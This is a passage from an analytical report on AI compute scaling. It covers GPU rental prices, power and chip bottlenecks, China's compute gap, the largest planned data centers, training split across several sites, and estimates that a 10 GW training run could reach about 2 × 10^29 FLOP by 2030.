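Renting chips that are already running is still expensive. SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that almost none were available to rent in early 2026. The hourly price of an Nvidia B200, a Blackwell chip, then rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December on the data firm Ornn's index, according to CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). SemiAnalysis's index rose less, from $5.52 to $6.62, according to InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026).

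These high hourly prices are for computers that are ready now, which are only a small part of the market. At $8.92 an hour, a gigawatt of about 573,000 chips would bring in $45 billion a year if every chip were always rented. Patel puts ordinary prices at $10–15 billion per gigawatt a year. He expects most capacity to rent for under $20 billion even at the end of 2027, because cloud companies usually need a signed customer before they can borrow to build.

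New servers, meanwhile, are hard to sell. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in November. If chips already in use are expensive to rent at the same time, the likely explanation is a shortage of places to run new ones. CFi.CN also raises the concern that chipmakers may soon supply more chips than data centers can install.

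Weaker demand could also leave servers unsold, and there is some evidence of that. Brokers report that some AI startups are quietly renting out servers they don't need (The Information, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). SpaceX cut its hourly price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 after Anthropic handed some back (Parekh, 2026, *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). Still, $11 is above the B200 price in either index, so the cut may only have reduced an unusually high premium.

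New US rules have also freed some chips by restricting remote access for Chinese customers. The head of one cloud company told TechCrunch that about 1 GW might return to the market, InternetUA reports. That is about 3% of the capacity Patel expects the world to add in 2026. Ornn saw one small drop in on-demand prices when the restrictions took effect.

A slowdown in what customers spend on AI would matter more. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that the price of AI output has plunged this year because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Usage has surged, but spending growth has slowed sharply, most of all at the companies that use AI most. AI companies can't keep paying more for chips while charging less for their output unless each chip produces much more. If spending stays weak, demand will become the limit, and the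 ceilings in the first table will matter less.

The other two prices suggest shortages of both power equipment and chips. There is little evidence on turbine prices beyond the one buyer who paid extra for a place in the queue, though Patel has also heard of people buying turbines to resell them. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) reported that memory prices were doubling again in February, and in August Patel said that memory makers were still raising prices very quickly. TSMC was raising its prices slowly, so the price of its wafers is a poor guide to how scarce they are.

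Powered buildings appear to be the main limit in late 2026, with chips close behind. The best evidence is the unsold servers, but that evidence is only a few weeks old, and weak demand could also explain why the servers are unsold.

### Why limits ease at different speeds

A company can decide within weeks to do without backup generators, but getting more engines, factories or trained electricians takes years, and a new transmission line can take over a decade.

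Shortages tend to end first where supply can grow fastest, as happened with packaging for AI chips. On-site generators could also relieve the electricity shortage quickly. EUV tools are likely to remain scarce for longer because their supply chain is long. Even a quick remedy can fail if everyone chooses it at once, as happened with turbines.

Money affects all of these speeds, including how fast chip suppliers expand. The 90–100 GW that Patel forecasts for 2029 would cost $4.1–4.5 trillion at $45 billion per gigawatt, so world spending would have to grow by about 60–65% a year from 2026. If spending grows more slowly, the lack of finance could show up as a shortage of chips or generators.

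Different limits can bind in different places at the same time. A developer in Northern Virginia may wait years for a grid connection, while another in rural Louisiana has power on the way but too few electricians nearby. A small cloud company may have a site but no loan. Chips are easier to move than any of these, so a delay in Virginia can free servers for a site in Texas. That raises the national total only if Texas has a powered building ready for them.

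Moving chips between countries is harder, because governments restrict it.

### China has power but few chips

*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's huge power buildout as its one clear advantage in AI. Despite this advantage, Patel estimates that China's share of the world's new AI capacity, measured in watts, has fallen from 30–35% in 2022 to less than 10%, while the US share has risen from 45–50% to 70%. He attributes the change partly to American export controls on advanced chips and partly to American investors, who have been more willing to bet on AI startups.

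Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI sites for Epoch AI. Satellite images of the campus, in Inner Mongolia, show three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. They excluded one zone because it has too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. Using a cooling model, they estimate that four buildings in the other two zones can support 286 MW of IT capacity. Three of those four buildings seem to be running. One image shows water vapor above a cooling tower, and another shows colored ghosting around the fans, a sign that they were moving.

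Cottier and Bye estimated from Huawei's chip sales that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these equal 81,000 H100e (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of the computing performance at Colossus 2.

The fourth building appeared complete but was not yet operating in September. It may have lacked chips, or Huawei may have been testing it. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 351 MW and 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028. That would double its power from the present 170 MW but raise its computing performance by only about 74%.

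Chinese companies are planning larger sites. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at another site in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). But Huawei's total output is still small, at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's in computing performance, according to Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026).

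High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main reason Huawei's AI computing output trails Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and that the gap will narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. By then Nvidia will also get about nine times as much computing performance from each gigabyte of memory, because Huawei can't use the most advanced manufacturing processes. Together, these gaps would leave Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

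Patel is more optimistic about Chinese production. He expects Chinese factories to supply 5–10 GW of AI chips in 2028, and thinks it reasonable that China could add 50 GW in 2029, including some foreign chips. He would count that 50 GW as about 20 GW of American chips. Epoch AI's estimate implies much less for 2028. If Nvidia sold 40 GW of chips that year and Huawei's chips needed five times as much power for the same work, Huawei's 1% would come to 2 GW. Other Chinese chip designers would add to that, but they need HBM too.

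## How large can one training site become?

Colossus 2 in Memphis, the world's largest AI data center, has about 1.25 GW of IT capacity, less than 4% of the roughly 34 GW in AI data centers worldwide. World capacity is a poor guide to the size of one training run, because rival companies each own part of it and use much of it to run finished models for customers. Companies also share sites. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2.

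### Why training chips sit close together

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in a long series of steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, work out how every parameter should change, and apply the changes before the next step begins. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide the work:

- **Tensor parallelism** splits a single matrix multiplication among several chips, which exchange results many times within a step.
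- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of chips some of the model's layers, and each group passes its results to the next.
- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a copy of the model and part of the batch. The groups combine their proposed changes once per step.

Large runs use all of these together. *Agora* (2026) explains that the chips exchange so much data that a badly designed system spends more time communicating than computing. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that in the company's Fairwater data centers, links inside a rack of 72 chips carry 1.8 terabytes a second, while the network between racks carries 0.1 terabytes a second per chip. Microsoft gave the Atlanta building two stories to keep the cables short. Even tens of meters of extra fiber can cause a measurable delay, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the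 Distributed AI Supercomputer*, because the chips exchange data so many times in each step.

### Records since 2024

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing performance at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from 80,000 H100e at a Google site in Nebraska to about 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. The record grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, though errors in the size and date of each site could put the rate between about 2.3 and 5.1.

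The record for IT capacity at a single site rose from 237 MW in mid-2024 to 946 MW in June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the record grows by a factor of 2.3 a year (90% interval 1.9 to 2.7), which means it doubles about every ten months. This is consistent with computing capacity growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, since AI hardware becomes about 40% more efficient each year (3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4). But the power trend is based on only six records, and in two of them Amazon's New Carlisle site broke its own record.

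Colossus 2 has since grown to 1.475 million H100e. Its computing performance is now almost exactly on the trend, and its power is about 10% below it. In 2019, the AI supercomputer with the largest power capacity was Summit in Tennessee, at 13 MW.

### The largest sites due by 2028

The table combines Epoch AI's power estimates from September and November 2026 with its computing estimates from June. Many of the power figures come from its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one site.

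| Site | IT capacity (MW) | H100e | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,531 | – | February 2027 |
| Goodnight (Google) | – | 2.0 million | October 2027 |
| Cedar Rapids (QTS) | – | 3.5 million | November 2027 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | 1,632 | 3.7 million | January 2028 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,925 | 1.7 million | March 2028 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 2,263 | – | May 2028 |
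| Stargate New Mexico (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,750 | – | 2028 |

In June, Epoch AI expected no site to have meaningfully more computing performance than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 may slightly extend its own record before then. Cedar Rapids and Hyperion would then bring the record back close to its trend.

The record-setting sites planned for 2028, however, would have only about half the power that the trend predicts. Epoch AI's estimates seem to assume much more efficient chips. Hyperion would have 2.5 times the computing performance that Colossus 2 has today, with only 31% more power. When Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to the planned sites, power grew by 1.5 times a year, doubling about every 20 months. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown, because completion dates can be wrong by six months or more.

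A site missing from the list could also set a record. SpaceX is the company most likely to build such a site, because SemiAnalysis expects it to add about 8 GW in 2027, and the Colossus 2 expansion accounts for less than 0.3 GW of that.

Plans for a site can also shrink. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the Wisconsin site would need 3.3 GW of facility power by late 2027. The current estimate works out to 2.7 GW at a PUE of 1.2, reached about six months later. Some of the change may come from better estimates, since the first projection was unusually speculative.

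### Could one site keep up until 2030?

If the power record kept growing by 2.3 times a year from Colossus 2's present size, it would reach:

1.246 GW × 2.3⁴ ≈ 35 GW of IT capacity in late 2030

If it grew 1.5 times a year, it would reach 6.3 GW. The table shows what each site would need, using a PUE of 1.3 and the labor estimates for conventional construction. The table also compares gas supply with the pipeline planned for Oracle's New Mexico campus, which could carry enough gas for about 2.4 GW.

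| | 2.3 times a year | 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| IT capacity | 35 GW | 6.3 GW |
| Facility power | 45 GW | 8.2 GW |
| Largest US transmission corridors needed, if all power comes from the grid | 7 or 8 | 2 |
| New Mexico-size gas pipelines needed, if all power comes from on-site gas | 19 | 3 or 4 |
| Construction workers in the final year | 120,000–210,000 | 13,000–22,000 |

The first column is unrealistic. Its 45 GW is about half of Texas's record peak demand, and the site would have to add about 20 GW of IT capacity in its last year. For comparison, the middle estimate of what the power supply will allow the whole United States to add in 2030 is 37 GW.

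The second column is closer to what developers are planning. In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a campus in Ohio with at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The developer plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. The first 800 MW of computing capacity is due in 2028, and construction will continue through 2032. If the developer added the rest at a steady pace, the campus would have about 5 GW by the end of 2030.

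Meta plans to build 5 GW of capacity at its Hyperion site in Louisiana and has raised the site's budget from $10 billion to $50 billion, according to *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). At Epoch AI's prices, $50 billion would pay for most of the buildings and equipment but few of the chips. The local utility, Entergy, plans ten gas plants to serve the site, according to IEEFA's *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026). The first three have a planned capacity of 2.26 GW in total. If the other seven are as large, all ten will have about 7.5 GW of nameplate capacity, or 5.7 GW at PJM's 75% rating for this type of plant.

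That would be enough for Meta's campus, but probably not before 2030. One of the plants is already over budget, and in November 2026 Entergy was still preparing to ask regulators to approve the other seven (Hawkins, 2026, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar*). PJM estimates that a gas project takes 44 months, so one that started in early 2027 would finish in late 2030.

SpaceX's proposed Colossus 3 in Arizona could draw up to 6 GW, but the county has not approved it. The planning commission is due to vote on December 9, 2026, but the state's attorney general has asked for a delay. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) cites a local report that the site would run on gas turbines until the regional utility could generate enough power. SpaceX has offered to pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades.

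Given these plans, 4 to 7 GW of IT capacity is a reasonable estimate for the largest site at the end of 2030. Even the low end would require a site more than three times as large as Colossus 2 is today.

### Splitting one run across 23 sites

A company that needs more power than one region can supply could train a single model at several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) describes how this might work for a training run using 10 GW of facility power, equal to about 7.4 GW of IT capacity. In its scenario, data centers would be built beside 23 gas plants in the eastern United States, each with about 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of fiber-optic cable would connect the data centers.

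The sites would use data parallelism, which needs the least communication. Each would process part of every batch, then send its proposed changes around the ring so that all the sites could apply the same combined update. The time this takes depends on the model and the network:

- The run lasts 100 days and processes 2,000 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, it has about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.
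- The model has 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, one set of changes is about 1.15 petabits, or 1.15 million gigabits.
- A connection of 6 petabits a second sends that in 0.19 seconds. The signal's trip around the ring adds 0.024 seconds.

(0.19 + 0.024) ÷ 4.8 ≈ 4.5%

The run would therefore take at most about five days longer than at a single site. The delay could be shorter, because chips can start sending some changes while still calculating others.

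A connection of 6 petabits a second has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million: $290 million to lay the fiber and $120 million for switches. Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion before any chips, so the network would add less than 1% to that cost.

The batch size is one of the less certain assumptions. Larger batches give a more accurate estimate of how the parameters should change, but beyond some size the extra text helps very little. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from smaller experiments, and it is 17 times the largest batch DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. If the useful limit were half as large, each step would take 2.4 seconds and the delay would double to about 9%. Doubling the network's capacity would bring the delay back to 5% and raise the cost to about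 $560 million. The conclusion would still hold because digging the trench costs far more than adding fiber to it.

The power supply is a more serious problem. The largest of the 23 plants generates only 2% of its potential annual output, but it runs when the grid is short of electricity. Data centers next to such plants would have to cut their demand at those times. A training run spread over many sites could adjust by giving less text to any site that had to slow down. Epoch AI doesn't expect these plants to be available and uses them only to show that spare power exists within reach of a network.

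### Why developers still prefer one campus

Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first and spread training over distant sites only when they can't get enough power in one place. A long-distance network adds equipment that can fail and requires permits in many states. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that need more communication than a long-distance network could carry.

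Smaller sites are easier to power. Utilities took more than 55 months to process requests above 200 MW, and they worry about building lines for a huge customer that might go bankrupt. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some locations could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work".

One of Epoch AI's arguments for spreading training across multiple sites has weakened. In October 2025, Epoch knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation, but the Shackelford County campus in Texas is now due to have more than two gigawatts.

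### What companies have built so far

Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia also sells networking equipment for training across sites, which it promotes in *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* (2026).

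Microsoft has the most advanced publicly announced effort to run one training job across distant sites. In November 2025, it announced that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire. A signal takes about 6 milliseconds to travel that far through fiber. Microsoft said that large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. It also said that it had added over 120,000 miles of fiber in a year. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager says that a network of sites supports one training job.

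Microsoft also wants to move different kinds of work between the sites, so the link doesn't prove that it trains its largest models across both. In June 2026 Epoch AI still described clusters spanning several campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below the largest scale. Linking sites could still matter soon. Epoch AI expected the Wisconsin site to reach 890,000 H100e in February 2027, during a period when few individual sites are due to set records. Together with Atlanta's 769,000, that would be more than Colossus 2 has now.

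Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, is easier to divide between data centers. The chips that generate the attempts need a fresh copy of the model from time to time, but they don't have to take part in every calculation. *TensorHub* (2026) tested this with 16 training chips in one data center and 8 generating chips in another. One group of generating chips fetched each new copy over the slow connection between the data centers and shared it locally with the other groups. Each training step took 60 seconds, compared with 68 when every group fetched its own copy. The test used a model with 9 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the one in Epoch AI's design.

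Sites can also combine their changes less often, but this can make the model worse. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained on three supercomputers that exchanged updates only once every 1,000 steps. Communication added 6% to the running time. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for one trained at a single site.

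Training over the ordinary internet is even harder. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, sending a single update of the 72-trillion-parameter model would take more than seven months. Projects that train this way are growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to match the leading companies' computing power this decade.

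## How much computation could the largest training run use by 2030?

Researchers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, called FLOP. A run with 10 GW of IT capacity could reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, roughly 400 times the largest run on public record. Six factors determine the total:

FLOP = world capacity × developer's share × share of its chips in the run × performance per gigawatt × utilization × duration

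The first three factors give the run's power in gigawatts. Multiplying that by performance per gigawatt gives the chips' peak speed. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve, and duration is the length of the run in seconds.

AI data centers had about 34 GW of IT capacity worldwide in late 2026. The middle estimates of what the US power supply allows are 23 GW of new capacity in 2027 and 31 GW in each of 2028 and 2029. If the United States adds that much and continues to account for 70% of new capacity worldwide, the world will have about 155 GW at the start of 2030. Dylan Patel's forecasts of annual additions would bring the total to about 250 GW instead.

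### How much do the leading developers have?

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its computing capacity in gigawatts of electric power. To convert that capacity into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI rents the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. The resulting estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, close to the 1.64 million calculated separately from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing.

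The other estimates are weaker. Anthropic's figure starts from 1.4 GW, which comes from a memo that OpenAI, its main rival, wrote for investors. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. This may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI had to guess how Google divides its chips between the AI lab, cloud customers and products such as advertising.

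| Developer | H100e in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the world's running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

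The last column shows each central estimate as a share of the total capacity running, which is 16 million H100e if chips take one quarter to enter service and 12 million if they take two. The five developers together used 38–51% of that total. Much of the rest was probably used to recommend posts and advertisements, run models from smaller developers, or support fields such as biology and video.

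### Why the leaders can't outgrow the world for long

In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. The figures in the table, published in September, give 18–24%.

You's example starts with a 20% share for the two companies. If they quadruple their computing every year, as OpenAI roughly did in 2024 and 2025, and the world triples its own, as it did in 2025, their share grows by a third each year:

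20% → 27% → 36% → 47% → 63% → 84%

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. It would reach 112% in the sixth year, which is impossible, so before then either the two companies' growth must slow to the world's rate or the world's growth must speed up. If the world total grew only 2.5 times a year, the recent rate for chip sales in Epoch AI's data, the share would pass 80% in three years.

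Speeding up growth in the world's total computing to a quadrupling every year would require capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even with chips getting cheaper for the same performance. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to make the economy grow dramatically faster.

Patel expects a similar rise in the two companies' share. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in August that they would take about 30% of new capacity in 2026 and 40–50% in 2027. If they took 45% of 50 GW in 2027, they would add 22.5 GW and grow from about 11 GW to 34 GW. Adding 50 GW to today's world total of 34 GW gives 84 GW, so their share would be 40%, close to the 36% in You's example after two years. Their share would be lower if today's world total leaves out some of the other AI capacity.

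Patel's forecast may be high. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have about 17 GW each at the end of 2027, while OpenAI's internal forecast was for "low double-digit" gigawatts. His figures also include computers that Amazon and other cloud companies use to serve the two companies' models, and OpenAI and Anthropic can't simply switch those computers to training.

High prices could slow OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth well before they run out of other companies' chips to rent. To reach a combined 100 GW by the end of 2028, they would need 70–80% of that year's new capacity. Patel thinks they would have to pay $25–50 million a year per megawatt, because many smaller companies can make money at the ordinary price of $10–15 million. Google, Meta and Amazon might also refuse to sell them that much capacity. If safety rules kept OpenAI and Anthropic from releasing their best models, they would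 earn less from each megawatt and could not bid as high.

A 25% share for the largest developer in 2030 is therefore reasonable. This could happen if two companies together use half of all AI computing, or if a single company has pulled ahead.

### Why one run gets only some of the chips

With 25% of 155 GW, a developer would have 39 GW, but one run would get only part of it.

Patel estimates that a leading lab uses about 50% of its computing for research, 10% for developing the models it releases and 40% for running finished models (inference). When Anthropic trained Mythos, one of its most capable models, the first and largest stage used less than 200 MW for about two months. Patel estimates the company's capacity at around 2 GW, so that stage used at most a tenth of it.

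Researchers use the experiments to test new designs and data mixtures at small scale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as saying that developers want to be sure they have the right method before committing to a long run. A mistake in the full run could waste months of computing on hundreds of thousands of chips.

Chips used for training can't earn money from inference at the same time. A company that used 10 GW for a 120-day training run would give up about $160 billion of inference sales at $50 billion a year per gigawatt, the highest rate Anthropic has earned, if customers would buy that much. Renting out the chips for the same 120 days at $11 billion a year per gigawatt would bring in $36 billion.

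Reinforcement learning also uses a growing amount of computation. But according to Patel, generating more attempts at each task doesn't always improve the model, and a lab's chips are often too scattered to work on one job. He says Mythos's reinforcement learning used less power at any one time than the first stage of training, though it may have used more computation in total.

Forecasters disagree about how labs will divide their computing budgets between training and inference. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the electricity research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, cites an argument that developers should spend about equally on the two over time. More training makes every later answer better or cheaper, so it is worth more when a model has many users. Patel expects labs to move chips from inference to research and training as each chip earns more, but acknowledges that most people expect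 the opposite.

If the largest run used 25% of its developer's chips in 2030, it would have:

155 GW × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 10 GW

That requires the run's share to more than double from the Mythos level. It also requires linking multiple sites, because the largest single site will probably have only 4 to 7 GW.

### From gigawatts to operations

OpenAI had about 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt of IT capacity at the end of 2025, and newer sites such as Stargate Abilene have about 1.2 million. Chip specifications and guesses in Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), a LessWrong forum forecast, imply about 2.6 million for Nvidia's Rubin chips and 3.2 million for their successor, Feynman. Three million H100e per gigawatt is therefore a reasonable average for a large run in 2030. The newest chips could exceed that, but developers may want those to serve customers.

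An H100e counts operations on 8-bit numbers. Developers have trained most models with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, but an H100 processes them only half as fast. Rubin processes 8-bit numbers 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit numbers, which gives developers a strong reason to switch. DeepSeek and Nvidia have already trained models at least partly with 8-bit numbers.

Chips rarely reach their peak speed in training because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. EPRI puts typical utilization at 30–40% of peak speed. In a study of research and training budgets, Epoch AI assumes 15–35% for the first stage of training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning.

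Larger runs may have lower utilization, because dividing each training step among more chips leaves each chip less to do before it has to exchange results. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that this problem would limit runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, though processing more text in each step might overcome it. Assuming 35% utilization for a run ten times that size means assuming that engineers largely solve the problem.

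The duration of a training run is easier to estimate. GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100 days to train, and xAI's Grok 3 perhaps 120. According to Epoch AI, the training time of leading models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months are probably a mistake, because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a competitor could start later, train for less time and finish with a better model. At the recent growth rate, developers would reach nine months around 2027. After that, they could increase a run's total computation only by doing more computation per second.

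### A 10 GW run

The calculation for a 120-day run at 35% utilization is:

10 × 3,000,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 120 × 86,400 ≈ 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP

The H100's peak speed is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. The total would be about 1.1 × 10^29 operations at the H100's 16-bit speed, and 5 × 10^28 if the run used 16-bit numbers on chips like Rubin.

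The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Power of the run (GW) | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10 | 2.2 × 10^29 |
| The run uses 5% of the developer's chips | 2 | 4 × 10^28 |
| The run stays at one 5 GW site | 5 | 1.1 × 10^29 |
| Half the time goes to reinforcement learning at 12% utilization | 10 | 1.4 × 10^29 |
| The newest chips provide 4.6 million H100e per GW | 10 | 3.3 × 10^29 |
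| The world has 250 GW | 16 | 3.4 × 10^29 |
| The run uses half of the developer's chips | 20 | 4.3 × 10^29 |
| The run lasts nine months | 10 | 4.8 × 10^29 |

The size of the largest training run depends less on world capacity than on how many chips the developer decides to use and for how long. The estimate is the product of six factors, so small errors compound. If each factor were 30% too high, the estimate would be almost five times the true value.

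The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Its predecessor, Grok 3, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. The next table compares the 10 GW run with these and other models. Epoch AI labels the figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative, and the figure for 2026 is Nesov's estimate.

| Training run | FLOP | The 10 GW run is larger by |
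|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 11,000 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10^25 | 5,400 times |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1,400 times |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4 × 10^26 | 540 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 430 times |
| Largest models of 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 170 times |

Patel's description of Mythos implies a lower figure for 2026. At one million H100e per gigawatt and 35% utilization, 200 MW of capacity running for 60 days performs about 7 × 10^26 operations, not counting reinforcement learning.

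A 430-fold increase in the five years after Grok 4 is growth of 3.4 times a year. The training computation of leading language models has grown faster, at about 5 times a year since 2020. If it kept that pace from Grok 4 until mid-2030, the largest run would reach 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP. On the assumptions above, that run would take about 73 GW for 120 days or 32 GW for nine months. One developer is very unlikely to have 73 GW, which is nearly half of the world's 155 GW, and using 32 GW would occupy most of its chips for most of a year.

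### How earlier projections have held up

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold every year. It considered four possible limits and concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030.

| Limit | Largest run it would allow by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, with linked sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
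| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in passing data through the chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Power looked likeliest to bind first. To calculate how much a run of 2 × 10^29 would need, the researchers started with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with 27 MW of capacity. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But chips would be 4 times as efficient, 8-bit numbers would double their speed, and the run would last 3 times as long, for a combined saving of 24 times:

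27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5.6 GW

One forecast puts the power capacity of AI data centers in the United States at about 30 GW in 2030. It suggests that the largest company might hold 33% of that and use 80% of its share for one training run, which would give the run about 8 GW.

The 80% figure assumes that a developer uses as much computing to run its current model as it used to train it, and that the next model takes four times as much computing to train. Training the next model then takes four-fifths of the total. But this calculation doesn't count experiments separately, and by Patel's figures they use about half of a lab's computing.

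So far, Epoch AI's forecast has been much too low for total capacity and much too high for the share that one run uses. American AI data centers already have about 32 GW of facility power, four years ahead of that forecast. But Mythos's 200 MW was about 2% of the roughly 10 GW of IT capacity in those data centers at the end of 2025, far below the 26% that the two shares imply. The errors partly cancel. Fourfold yearly growth from Llama 3.1 would put the largest runs at about 10^27 FLOP in late 2026, between the figures for Mythos and Nesov's estimate.

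Chip production is also ahead of what the projection required. The researchers thought the world would need to make about 100 million H100e for one company to get the 20 million that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use. At recent growth rates, cumulative sales will pass 100 million in 2027. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about AI progress, predicted that the world would reach that level by December 2027.

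EPRI and Epoch AI made a similar forecast in August 2025, using growth rates:

growth in power = growth in training computation ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

They assumed that training computation would grow 4.2 times a year, while duration would grow by 10–20% a year and efficiency by 33–52% a year. The higher efficiency figure includes the switch to 8-bit numbers. Power would then grow about 2.6 times a year, with a range of 2.2 to 2.9. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, the largest run would need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. These figures are for facility power. The 10 GW run in the worked example would need about 13 GW of facility power, which is in the upper part of the 2030 range.

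At those rates, the largest run would have needed 220–290 MW in early 2026. Mythos's 200 MW would be 260 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.3, so the forecast has been accurate so far. The same paper forecast that American AI capacity would grow from 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW in 2030, which now looks far too slow. The paper did not model limits on the power supply, and it left open whether a 10 GW run would be feasible by 2030.

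Nesov did the calculation for each year, assuming three months of training at 40% utilization. The table compares each run with the capacity its developer directly controls at the end of the previous year.

| Year of the model | Power of the run (GW) | Developer's capacity (GW) | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 | 1–2 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 2027 | 1 | 3–4 | 6 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 3 | 10 | 2 × 10^28 |
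| 2029 | 5 | 17 | 8 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | 7 | 28 | 1 × 10^29 |
| 2031 | 11 | 40 | 2.2 × 10^29 |

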